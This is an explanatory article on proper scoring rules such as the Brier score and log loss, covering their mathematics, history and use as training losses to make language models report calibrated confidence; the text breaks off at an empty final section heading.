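# Proper scoring rules as training losses: how the Brier score and log loss are used to make language models report calibrated probabilities

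## Why a proper scoring rule rewards an honest probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability after the outcome is known. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, the formula turns that probability and the actual weather into a score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better average score by announcing anything other than the probability they believe. The two best-known examples are the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, and log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau were already testing the Brier score on rain forecasts in 1950.

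Researchers now use both formulas to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. It would help readers if the model put "80%" beside the answers it gets right four times in five and "30%" beside those it gets right three times in ten. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. Researchers hope to achieve it by using a proper scoring rule as the model's loss, the number that training reduces. Whether this works depends on a short piece of mathematics and on whether the training setup meets its assumptions.

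### The forecaster's problem

Suppose a forecaster looks at an answer to some question and believes that it is right with probability p. The forecaster has to report a number q between 0 and 1, and nothing forces q to equal p. Afterwards somebody checks the answer and records y = 1 if it was right and y = 0 if it was wrong. The scoring rule then charges a loss L(q, y), where lower is better. The forecaster does not know y when it reports, so the quantity that matters to it is the expected loss, the average of the two possible losses weighted by how likely each is:

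expected loss = p · L(q, 1) + (1 − p) · L(q, 0)

The rule is proper if, for every p, this expression is lowest when q = p. It is strictly proper if no other q gives an equally low value. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a standard reference, gives the same definitions for rewards instead of losses, which only flips the sign. Gneiting's lecture slides use the example of a company that buys forecasts from a consultant. The company expects the consultant's best assessment, but it can count on getting it only if quoting anything else would raise the consultant's expected penalty.

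A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. One example from Gneiting and Raftery's list is the zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster called most likely happens and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.7, a report of 0.7 scores 0.7 on average, but so do reports of 0.51 and 0.99. The rule is proper because no report has a higher average score than the honest one, but every report on the same side of one half ties with it, so the rule can't teach a forecaster to tell 70% from 99%.

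### Brier score and log loss, worked through

For a yes/no outcome the Brier score is L(q, y) = (q − y)². A right answer costs (1 − q)² and a wrong one costs q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last step completes the square. The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the report cannot change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and the penalty for misreporting is exactly the squared difference between the report and the belief.

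Log loss charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value also splits into a part that the report cannot touch and a part that it can:

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of p, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. The second term, KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which measures how far the report is from the belief. The divergence is never negative because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this inequality to q/p and to (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ p(q/p − 1) + (1 − p)((1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1) = 0. Equality holds only when q = p, so log loss is strictly proper too.

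The table gives expected losses for a forecaster who believes p = 0.7. The last column uses absolute error, |q − y|, a rule that looks equally reasonable.

| Report q | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same expected Brier score, since both miss by 0.2. Expected log loss is higher for the report of 0.9. For a report of 1 it is infinite, because that report will be wrong three times in ten and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, note that log loss has drawn criticism for being unbounded and for reacting strongly to small changes in the forecast. The Brier score for a yes/no question is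 never more than 1.

Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For p = 0.7 this is 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises, so the best report is 1. For any p below one half, the expected error rises with q and the best report is 0. A forecaster trained on absolute error would therefore round every belief to certainty. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about the linear score, which equals the probability given to the outcome that occurred. They grant that it has "intuitive appeal" but show that it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the outcome they think most likely.

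When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the forecaster reports a list of probabilities q₁, …, qₘ that add up to 1, and believes some list p₁, …, pₘ. The Brier score becomes the sum of (qⱼ − yⱼ)² over all classes, where yⱼ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest. Repeating the calculation for each class gives an expected loss of Σ(qⱼ − pⱼ)² + 1 − Σpⱼ². Log loss becomes −ln qᵢ for the class i that occurred, and its expected value still splits into entropy and divergence. It is the only strictly proper score for three or more classes that depends only on the probability of the observed outcome, which matters when the classes are all the tokens in a vocabulary. With two classes, the summed Brier score is twice the yes/no version because it counts the same error once for each class. Researchers use both conventions and do not always specify which.

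### Rain forecasts and gambling on the score

The squared error score came out of a half-century argument among weather forecasters about how to grade forecasts. One complaint was that any grading scheme tempts forecasters to game it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters who found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score for probability forecasts and claimed that under it, a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to back them is "fooling nobody but himself". His three-page paper does not prove this in general. It gives the formula for the best forecast when a forecaster repeats the same probabilities on every occasion (they should match the frequencies of the outcomes) and asserts the rest.

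The log score came slightly later. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and they also credit him with the general idea of propriety. Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term "proper" in 1968.

### Where proper scores come from

The Brier score and log loss belong to a very large family of proper scoring rules. The two algebraic proofs don't show this, but a picture shows how to construct every rule in the family.

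If an answer has probability p of being right, a forecaster who honestly reports p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a dome that is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. A forecaster who always reports 0.9 has a loss of 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right, so their expected loss is a straight line from 0.81 at p = 0 to 0.01 at p = 1. The line touches the dome at p = 0.9 and lies above it everywhere else. At p = 0.7, the line is at 0.25 and the dome is at 0.21, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 adds 0.04 to their expected loss.

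Every possible report corresponds to one such tangent line, and for a given belief p the lowest line is the one that touches the dome at p. Nothing in this argument used the particular shape of the Brier dome. So take any smooth dome H(q), draw the tangent at each point q, and read off the losses where the tangent meets the two edges of the graph:

loss if right = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q)

loss if wrong = H(q) − qH′(q)

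with H′(q) the slope of the dome at q. The result is a strictly proper score. At q = 0.7 the Brier dome has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, so the formulas give 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09 and 0.21 + 0.28 = 0.49, which are (1 − 0.7)² and 0.7² as they should be.

The construction also works in reverse, so every proper score has a dome, apart from some technical conditions about infinite values. Each report's expected loss, plotted against p, is a straight line. The lower edge of all these lines shows the lowest expected loss that any report can achieve at each p, and the lower edge of a collection of straight lines always bulges upwards. For log loss, the dome is the entropy H(p), whose sides become vertical at 0 and 1, which is why false certainty gets an infinite penalty. Absolute error also has a lower edge, but it is a tent with a peak at one half, and only the lines for q = 0 and q = 1 lie along its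 sides. The line for a report of 0.7 touches the tent only at the peak. At p = 0.7 it lies above the tent, so someone who believes 0.7 can expect a lower loss by reporting 1.

With more than two classes, the dome sits over the set of all probability lists, and tangent planes replace the tangent lines. Gneiting and Raftery work with rewards, so their dome is upside down and their theorem uses convex functions. In that theorem, a score is strictly proper exactly when it arises in this way from a strictly convex function. They name the version for finitely many outcomes after McCarthy and Savage. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result from McCarthy's characterisation in 1956, through Hendrickson and Buehler's extension to continuous quantities in 1971, to Gneiting and Raftery's complete statement. John McCarthy, better known as a founder of artificial intelligence, recalled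 in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy, 1981) that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had placed the 1956 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*.

Since any dome will do, propriety alone does not pick out a loss. What distinguishes one proper score from another is where the dome bends most, because a sharp bend makes a given misreport expensive. The Brier dome bends equally everywhere. The entropy dome bends most near the edges. Compare a forecaster who believes 0.99 and says 0.90 with one who believes 0.55 and says 0.46. Both miss by 0.09, and under the Brier score both pay 0.0081 extra. Under log loss the first pays about 0.071 extra and the second about 0.016. A developer who cares about the difference between "almost certain" and "very likely" has a reason to prefer log loss; one who worries that a few confident mistakes will dominate the training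 signal has a reason to prefer Brier. (The same choice can also be read as a choice of weights over the thresholds at which a user would act on the answer or abstain.)

### Calibration is only part of the grade

Brier's paper contains ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. They scored 0.19 on his two-class version of the score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44.

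A constant forecast of 30% is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but it is useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy made this exact in 1973 by splitting the Brier score into parts. Sort the answers into groups by the probability reported, so that group k contains all the answers given q_k. Let w_k be the group's share of all answers, o_k the fraction of the group that was right, and o the fraction right overall. Within a group, the average Brier score is (q_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k), by the same algebra as before with o_k in the place of p. Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

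Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ w_k(q_k − o_k)², the squared gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration.
- resolution = Σ w_k(o_k − o)², how far the groups differ from the overall average. Higher is better.
- uncertainty = o(1 − o), which depends on the questions and answers and not on the reported probabilities.

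An invented example with 100 answers shows how the terms trade off. Fifty answers are to easy questions and are right 90% of the time, and fifty are to hard questions and are right 30% of the time. Overall 60% are right, so the uncertainty term is 0.24. One forecaster gives every answer a probability of 60%. A second can tell easy questions from hard ones and gives 90% and 30%. A third can also tell them apart but is overconfident, and gives 100% and 60%.

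| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 100% or 60% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.81 |

The overconfident forecaster has a better Brier score than the calibrated but uninformative one, 0.20 against 0.24. That ranking seems right, since a user can at least learn from the overconfident one which answers to double-check. But a lower Brier score is not by itself evidence of better calibration. The score may have fallen because the forecaster became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, or because the answers became more accurate and the uncertainty term shrank.

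Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can achieve it by stating extreme probabilities without evidence. Resolution depends on the outcomes too, because it measures how much outcome frequencies differ between groups of cases that received different forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, sharper forecasts also have higher resolution, because the outcome frequencies differ between groups by exactly as much as the forecasts do.

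The last two columns of the table show the measures that papers on language models report most often besides the Brier score. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, for example ten bins of equal width. It is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

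Neither expected calibration error (ECE) nor AUROC is a proper score, and each would fail as a training loss for a different reason. A forecaster who always says 60%, and is right 60% of the time, has an ECE of zero, so ECE gives it no reason to tell easy questions from hard ones. ECE can also reward false certainty when bins hold few answers. The error in a bin with a single answer is |q − y|, the absolute difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, and a forecaster who is unsure but leans one way minimizes its expected value by reporting 0 or 1. In larger bins, overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a forecaster who divides every confidence by ten keeps the same AUROC, even though it now reports 9% instead of 90% for its best answers. Both measures are still useful for diagnosis, since ECE roughly tracks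 the reliability term and AUROC gives some indication of whether the forecaster can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proofs above hold when the forecaster minimises expected loss and the outcome probability p stays fixed as q varies, but either condition can fail.

A proper score may not elicit an honest probability from a forecaster who cares about something other than its average loss. Economists who pay people for forecasts have long known that cautious people report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, because a report of 50% pays the same whatever happens. Suppose a person receives 1 minus the Brier loss and values that payment by its logarithm, a standard model of risk aversion. If they believe the probability is 0.7, their best report is about 0.62. An experimenter who knows the person's attitude to risk can correct for this by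 changing the payments. Rescaling a score can also distort reports. A proper score stays proper if it is multiplied by a positive constant or if something that doesn't depend on the report is added to it. But meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast on the same occasions, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

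The forecaster may also have another stake in the report. For example, the people who judge the answers may like a confident tone, which gives the forecaster a bonus of 0.1q on top of its Brier score. It then minimises (q − p)² − 0.1q by reporting q = p + 0.05. This small bonus adds five percentage points of overconfidence to every report where p is at most 0.95.

Finally, the forecaster must not be able to change the outcome, through its report or any other action. When an event has probability p, the lowest expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and zero at p = 0 or p = 1. A forecaster who could influence the event would therefore improve their score by making it more predictable. A weather forecaster cannot make it rain, but a language model that writes an answer and then forecasts whether it is correct is closer to the position of someone who can influence the event.

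The proof is about what a forecaster believes, but training has no access to beliefs. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the average loss over a large set of examples. Gneiting and Raftery call this use of scores optimum score estimation, which means choosing the parameters with the best average score on the data. If the data really come from some setting of the parameters, the estimate approaches that setting as the sample grows. This is reassuring, but it assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the right probabilities, that the search finds the best parameters, and that later questions resemble the training questions.

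### Whose probability is the true one?

Nearly every account of proper scores refers to a "true probability", which can sound odd for questions of fact, since "Canberra" is simply the right answer to a question about the capital of Australia. The phrase makes sense if the probability is defined relative to the information the forecaster has. In the lecture slides *Proper scoring rules*, Ziegel writes that the forecast should approximate the distribution of the outcome given X, where X is the available information. An answer then has a 70% probability of being right if it is right in 70% of the cases that look the same to the forecaster as this one.

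Two forecasters can therefore give different probabilities for one event and both be correct. In the example with easy and hard questions, the correct probability is 60% for a forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds apart, and 90% or 30%, depending on the question, for one who can. The better-informed forecaster has a lower expected loss, 0.15 against 0.24, so a proper score rewards gathering and using information as well as reporting honestly. According to the LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a forecaster who receives b times the log score gains, on average, b times the amount of information that a piece of news carries about the outcome.

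A language model can base its stated probability only on what the network can extract from the question, the answer it has written and what its parameters retain from training. No proper score can make the probability reflect more information than that. If nothing in the network distinguishes a correct recollection from a plausible invention, the best it can do is report the average success rate over both.

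### Three different probabilities in a language model

A language model involves at least three numbers that people call its confidence.

The first is the probability of the next token. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, as Shao and colleagues set out. A model asked who wrote *Middlemarch* might give 0.55 to "George", 0.25 to "Middlemarch" (as the start of a full sentence), 0.1 to "The" and 0.05 to "Mary", since George Eliot's real name was Mary Ann Evans. All four can lead to a right answer, so the 0.55 is the probability that "George" comes next, not the probability that the answer is correct.

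That chance is the correctness probability, meaning the probability that the model's answer will be marked right, given the evidence the model has. It does not appear in the output, so researchers can only estimate it from many answers for which the model had similar evidence. The outcome y comes from a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person. If the grader makes mistakes, training with a proper score teaches the model to report the probability of passing the grader, rather than the probability of being correct.

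A model's stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the figure it writes beside its answer, such as "80%". This figure is text, so it has its own token probabilities. A model might write "80%" with probability 0.4 and "90%" with probability 0.35, but these probabilities describe only how likely it is to write each figure. Ordinary training on text makes the figures resemble those people write in similar places. It doesn't train the model to match them to how often it is right unless a loss compares them with whether its answers are correct. For users, a calibrated model is one whose stated confidence matches its probability of being correct, and a proper score on next-token predictions does not guarantee this.

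### Training by reward

When the network computes the reported probability as a number, training can use calculus to find how each parameter affects the loss and adjust it directly. This doesn't work when the model writes its confidence as sampled text, because choosing a token at random is not a smooth operation. The usual solution is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, the grader marks it, a formula turns the mark into a reward, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make responses with higher rewards more likely. The simplest formula is a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for an answer marked right and 0 otherwise. This reward ignores the written confidence, so it gives the model no incentive to lower "95%" to "60%" when 60% would be accurate. Adding the term −(q − y)², where q is the written confidence and y is the 0-or-1 mark, includes the Brier score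 in the reward.

Many experiments with such rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics problems. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, computes the reward for each, and subtracts the group's average. The original version also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes tokens in above-average responses more likely and tokens in below-average responses less likely, with limits on how far a single update can move the model.

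Suppose a model answers 70% of a certain kind of question correctly and its reward is minus the Brier score. A group of four responses contains a right and a wrong answer at 90% confidence, and a right and a wrong answer at 70%. The rewards are −0.01 and −0.81 for the first pair and −0.09 and −0.49 for the second, with an average of −0.35. Relative to that average, training most strongly reinforces the right answer at 90% (+0.34, against +0.26 for the right answer at 70%) and most strongly discourages the wrong answer at 90% (−0.46, against −0.14 for the wrong answer at 70%). If a group contained only right answers, training would favour the overconfident 90%. The honest 70% earns a higher reward only on average over many groups, at −0.21 against −0.25, and training has to detect that difference of 0.04 from single rewards that range from −0.01 to −0.81.

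## Scoring the next token: log loss and the Brier score in text training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, and reinforcement learning comes late in the process. In pretraining, the network predicts each token in an enormous collection of text (the corpus) from the tokens before it. The loss at each position is the log loss for the token that came next, so ordinary pretraining already minimises a strictly proper score. Whether this helps a user tell if an answer is right depends on which event the score applies to.

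### From tokens to whole texts

Let a text consist of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T. By the chain rule, its probability is the product of its token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

−ln p(x) = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The right side is the sum of the token losses in training, and the left side is the log loss for predicting the entire text at once. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, its losses are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.693. They sum to 1.609, which is −ln 0.2, and 0.2 is the product of the three probabilities.

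The expected log loss on whole texts then also splits into entropy and divergence. It is lowest when the model gives every text the probability with which that text occurs. Even then the loss doesn't reach zero, because the entropy remains. For example, even a perfect model can't predict with certainty what name an author will give a new character in a story.

### What the loss is proper for

This loss scores the model's prediction of which text comes next in the corpus. Suppose that 70 of every 100 passages beginning "Humans use only" continue with the myth about 10% of the brain. The best forecast then gives the myth a probability of 70%. If a model gave it 5% because the claim is false, its expected log loss would be about 1.5 nats higher per passage.

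Pretraining still teaches a model many true things, because people who write down the capital of France usually get it right. But that accuracy depends on the people who wrote the corpus, and the scoring rule can't supply it. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tries to measure how well pretrained models respect logical constraints and runs into the same difficulty, because models output distributions over a vocabulary, "not Bernoulli probabilities over validity events", which would give the probability that a statement holds.

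Pretraining also does not guarantee that a model can follow a distribution on request, such as when a user asks for a random number drawn in a particular way. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models often miss the intended distribution and that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, improves the match. One version trained models on completions sampled from the target distribution, and another gave them the target probabilities for each next token. Both helped across 12 models, including on families of distributions left out of training. A model that samples more faithfully from a requested distribution is not necessarily better at judging its own answers.

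### One answer in several wordings

Imagine a rather poorly informed model that answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with these probabilities:

| Text of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.24 |
| It is Paris | 0.16 |
| Lyon | 0.10 |
| The capital is Lyon | 0.06 |
| It is Lyon | 0.04 |

The model gives Paris 80% in total, but 80% doesn't appear in the table because each entry is the probability of a phrasing times the probability of a city. The model uses the bare name half the time, so "Paris" gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Anyone who took the probability of the most likely text as the model's confidence would report 40%. If the model is right on 80% of such questions, they would wrongly conclude that it is badly underconfident.

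In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explained that they showed models a list of possible answers because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", would otherwise compete for probability. If the question offers options labelled (A), (B) and (C), each answer has a single token and a single wording.

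For open questions, researchers can instead sample many answers, group them by meaning and count each group. In the example, about 80 of 100 samples would name Paris. That share estimates the probability the model gives to Paris in any wording. Whether answers given 80% probability are right 80% of the time has to be tested separately.

### Why long answers look improbable

A longer answer tends to have a lower probability because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of ten tokens has probability 0.35 and one of forty tokens has 0.015. The longer answer may be just as likely to be right, but it has more places where another word could have been used.

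A common remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens and undo the logarithm, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Both answers then get 0.9. But averaging reduces the influence of the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a sentence has twenty tokens, one of which is the name of a city, and the other nineteen each have probability 0.95. Lowering the name's probability from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the geometric mean only from 0.94 to 0.88, and the drop would be even smaller if the sentence had more high-probability tokens. These means also aren't probabilities, since they add up to more than 1 over all possible answers.

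Dividing each text's log loss by that text's own length makes the score improper. Suppose a two-token answer and a four-token answer are equally common, and the model gives the short one probability q. The expected loss is then −(0.5/2) ln q − (0.5/4) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 2/3 rather than the true 1/2, so the model minimizes its loss by overstating how common short answers are. Dividing the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the corpus avoids this problem because it rescales every text's loss equally.

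### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers turn a pretrained base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests and responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Early evidence suggested that base models were fairly well calibrated and that post-training made their calibration worse.

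Kadavath's team at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the answer options were lettered, the largest models' probabilities matched their success rates well on a broad range of multiple-choice tasks. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It got worse when the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. That option requires a model to judge whether each of the other options is right, not just compare them with one another.

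They also turned judging correctness into next-token prediction. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, so the probability of "(A)" is the model's forecast that the answer is correct. For answers taken from existing tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It had more difficulty judging its own answers, and without solved examples its probabilities mostly stayed near 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding examples helped considerably.

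In another experiment they sampled thirty answers to each question, recorded which were right, and used log loss to train an extra output of the network to predict directly whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia questions, the forecasts were well calibrated on new trivia. They transferred badly to LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, with an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. When the training data also included LAMBADA and two other tasks, the AUROC rose to 0.853 and the Brier score fell to 0.108. Log loss scored forecasts of correctness in both cases, so the poor transfer came from training on too narrow a range of questions.

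The best-known evidence on how post-training affects calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), whose calibration curves show that the model was clearly less well calibrated after post-training than before. The two versions did about equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, so post-training had changed how much probability the model put on its choices more than how often those choices were right.

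Some of this damage may be easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked very miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Dividing the network's raw outputs by this number before converting them into probabilities makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options, it turns 99% into about 86%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways no single temperature could correct.

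### When a proper loss calibrates an imperfect model

Nothing so far explains why the base models should be calibrated. No real network learns the true probabilities exactly, and the best model that training can find may be miscalibrated.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. The outcome is certainly 0 when some measurement x is below −1 and certainly 1 when x is above 1. In between, each outcome has a probability of 50%. The curve can't stay flat in the middle and jump at the edges, so it gives probabilities well above 50% as x approaches 1, where the outcome is still 1 only half the time. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher log loss, so training moves the model away from it.

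A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its output probabilities would reduce a strictly proper loss. For example, if a model assigns 80% probability to its answers on a large group of cases and is right on 70% of them, replacing every 80% with 70% would lower any such loss. A better-informed model could still have a much lower loss than a perfectly calibrated one.

Networks can't adjust their probabilities in arbitrary ways, so Błasiok and colleagues consider only smooth adjustments, whose size changes no faster than the original probability. For the Brier score, they define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in expected loss that such an adjustment can achieve. They prove that the square of the calibration error, measured in a smooth way without bins, is never larger than this gap. If no smooth adjustment can reduce the expected loss by more than 0.0001,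 the calibration error is at most 0.01. Conversely, if a model is nearly calibrated, smooth adjustments can reduce its expected loss only slightly.

The step from this theorem to large networks is less rigorous. A well-trained network has probably already learned any smooth adjustment to its predictions that would noticeably reduce the loss, since a few extra layers could compute it. This reasoning also requires loss on new data to fall along with training loss. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, but their loss on new images was much higher. Many language models are trained on most of their corpus only once, so the two losses are nearly the same.

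### From wordings to meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the same reasoning can apply to the 80% that the model gave to Paris across all its wordings. They call a model semantically calibrated if, on questions where 70% of its sampled answers share one meaning, that answer is right 70% of the time.

Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a total probability of 70% across all wordings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each of its wordings by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3 lowers the answer's total to 60% and raises the rest from 30% to 40%. Log loss then rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the reference text gives that answer, and falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288, on the other 40%. On average, it falls by about 0.023 per question, whichever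 wording the reference text uses. Token-level log loss therefore rewards calibration over meanings, even though its formula contains no term for meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

However, the network has to make the adjustment one token at a time, starting with the first, so it needs some estimate of what its answer will be before it has written anything. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but implausible for a long calculation. The researchers therefore predicted that calibration would fail when a model writes out its reasoning first (chain of thought). They also saw no reason for calibration to survive post-training with losses that aren't proper.

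They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they gave the model five solved examples, sampled fifty responses, and grouped the responses by meaning, often with another language model's help. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. The smallest models were about as well calibrated as the largest.

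Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, the base version and a version fine-tuned with log loss on example conversations were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the preferred response in a pair, and its loss isn't a proper score. The result fits the theory well, although it comes from a single family of models.

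With chain of thought, base models unexpectedly became underconfident on mathematics, because the most common of their fifty answers was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. As a more direct test, the team trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated.

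It is a theorem that a model is calibrated exactly when no useful adjustment remains. But it is still an assumption that pretraining finds every easy improvement, and the experiments support it on only four datasets. The assumption also covers only questions that resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about popular misconceptions, as a place where calibration could fail. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but the model was shown lettered answer options. Measuring semantic confidence also takes many samples per question, and the result is not the figure a model writes when a user asks how sure it is.

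Later papers mostly agree that post-training harms calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 21.2% for GPT-4o, and 25.2% on medical questions for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with fine-tuning and DPO. Using a pretrained model's confidence as a reference reduced these to 7.0% and 5.4% without labelled answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the conversational format contributes to the problem, citing evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Rewarding only correctness worsens calibration further, and later experiments try to repair this.

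### Why pretraining uses log loss

The Brier score is also strictly proper, so developers could in principle pretrain with it instead. This is harder because only log loss can be computed from the probability of the observed text alone.

To see why, suppose the loss is f(qᵢ) when outcome i occurs, for some smooth function f. The expected loss is Σ pᵢ f(qᵢ), and the q's must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another can't lower the expected loss, so pᵢ f′(qᵢ) must be equal for all outcomes. A proper score has its minimum at q = p, so pᵢ f′(pᵢ) must be equal for all outcomes, for every choice of p. With three or more outcomes, p₁ can stay fixed while p₂ varies and a third probability changes to keep the total at 1. The product p f′(p) must therefore be constant, which means f is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. With two outcomes,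 fixing one probability also fixes the other, so the condition only relates p to 1 − p. The yes/no Brier score satisfies this condition, which is why it can also depend only on the probability of what happened. Shao and colleagues credit the general theorem to Bernardo in 1979.

Computing a Brier score for a whole text would require summing the squared probabilities of all possible texts. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^T texts of length T, or about 10⁹⁴ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 20 tokens.

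Shao and colleagues, at Tencent's WeChat AI, avoid the problem by scoring each position separately, where there are only V outcomes. Up to a constant, their loss is the multi-class Brier score added up over the positions t, with pₜⱼ the probability of token j given the true preceding tokens:

Σₜ Σⱼ (pₜⱼ − yₜⱼ)²

When the Brier score is applied to each token, the expected loss at each position is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true distribution of the next token given the preceding ones. If they match at every position, then by the chain rule the product of the token probabilities is the true probability of the text. The best possible model is therefore the same as under log loss. But the sum of token-level Brier scores isn't the Brier score of the whole text, and a model that falls short of the optimum will trade off errors differently under each loss.

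### What happened when Brier replaced log loss

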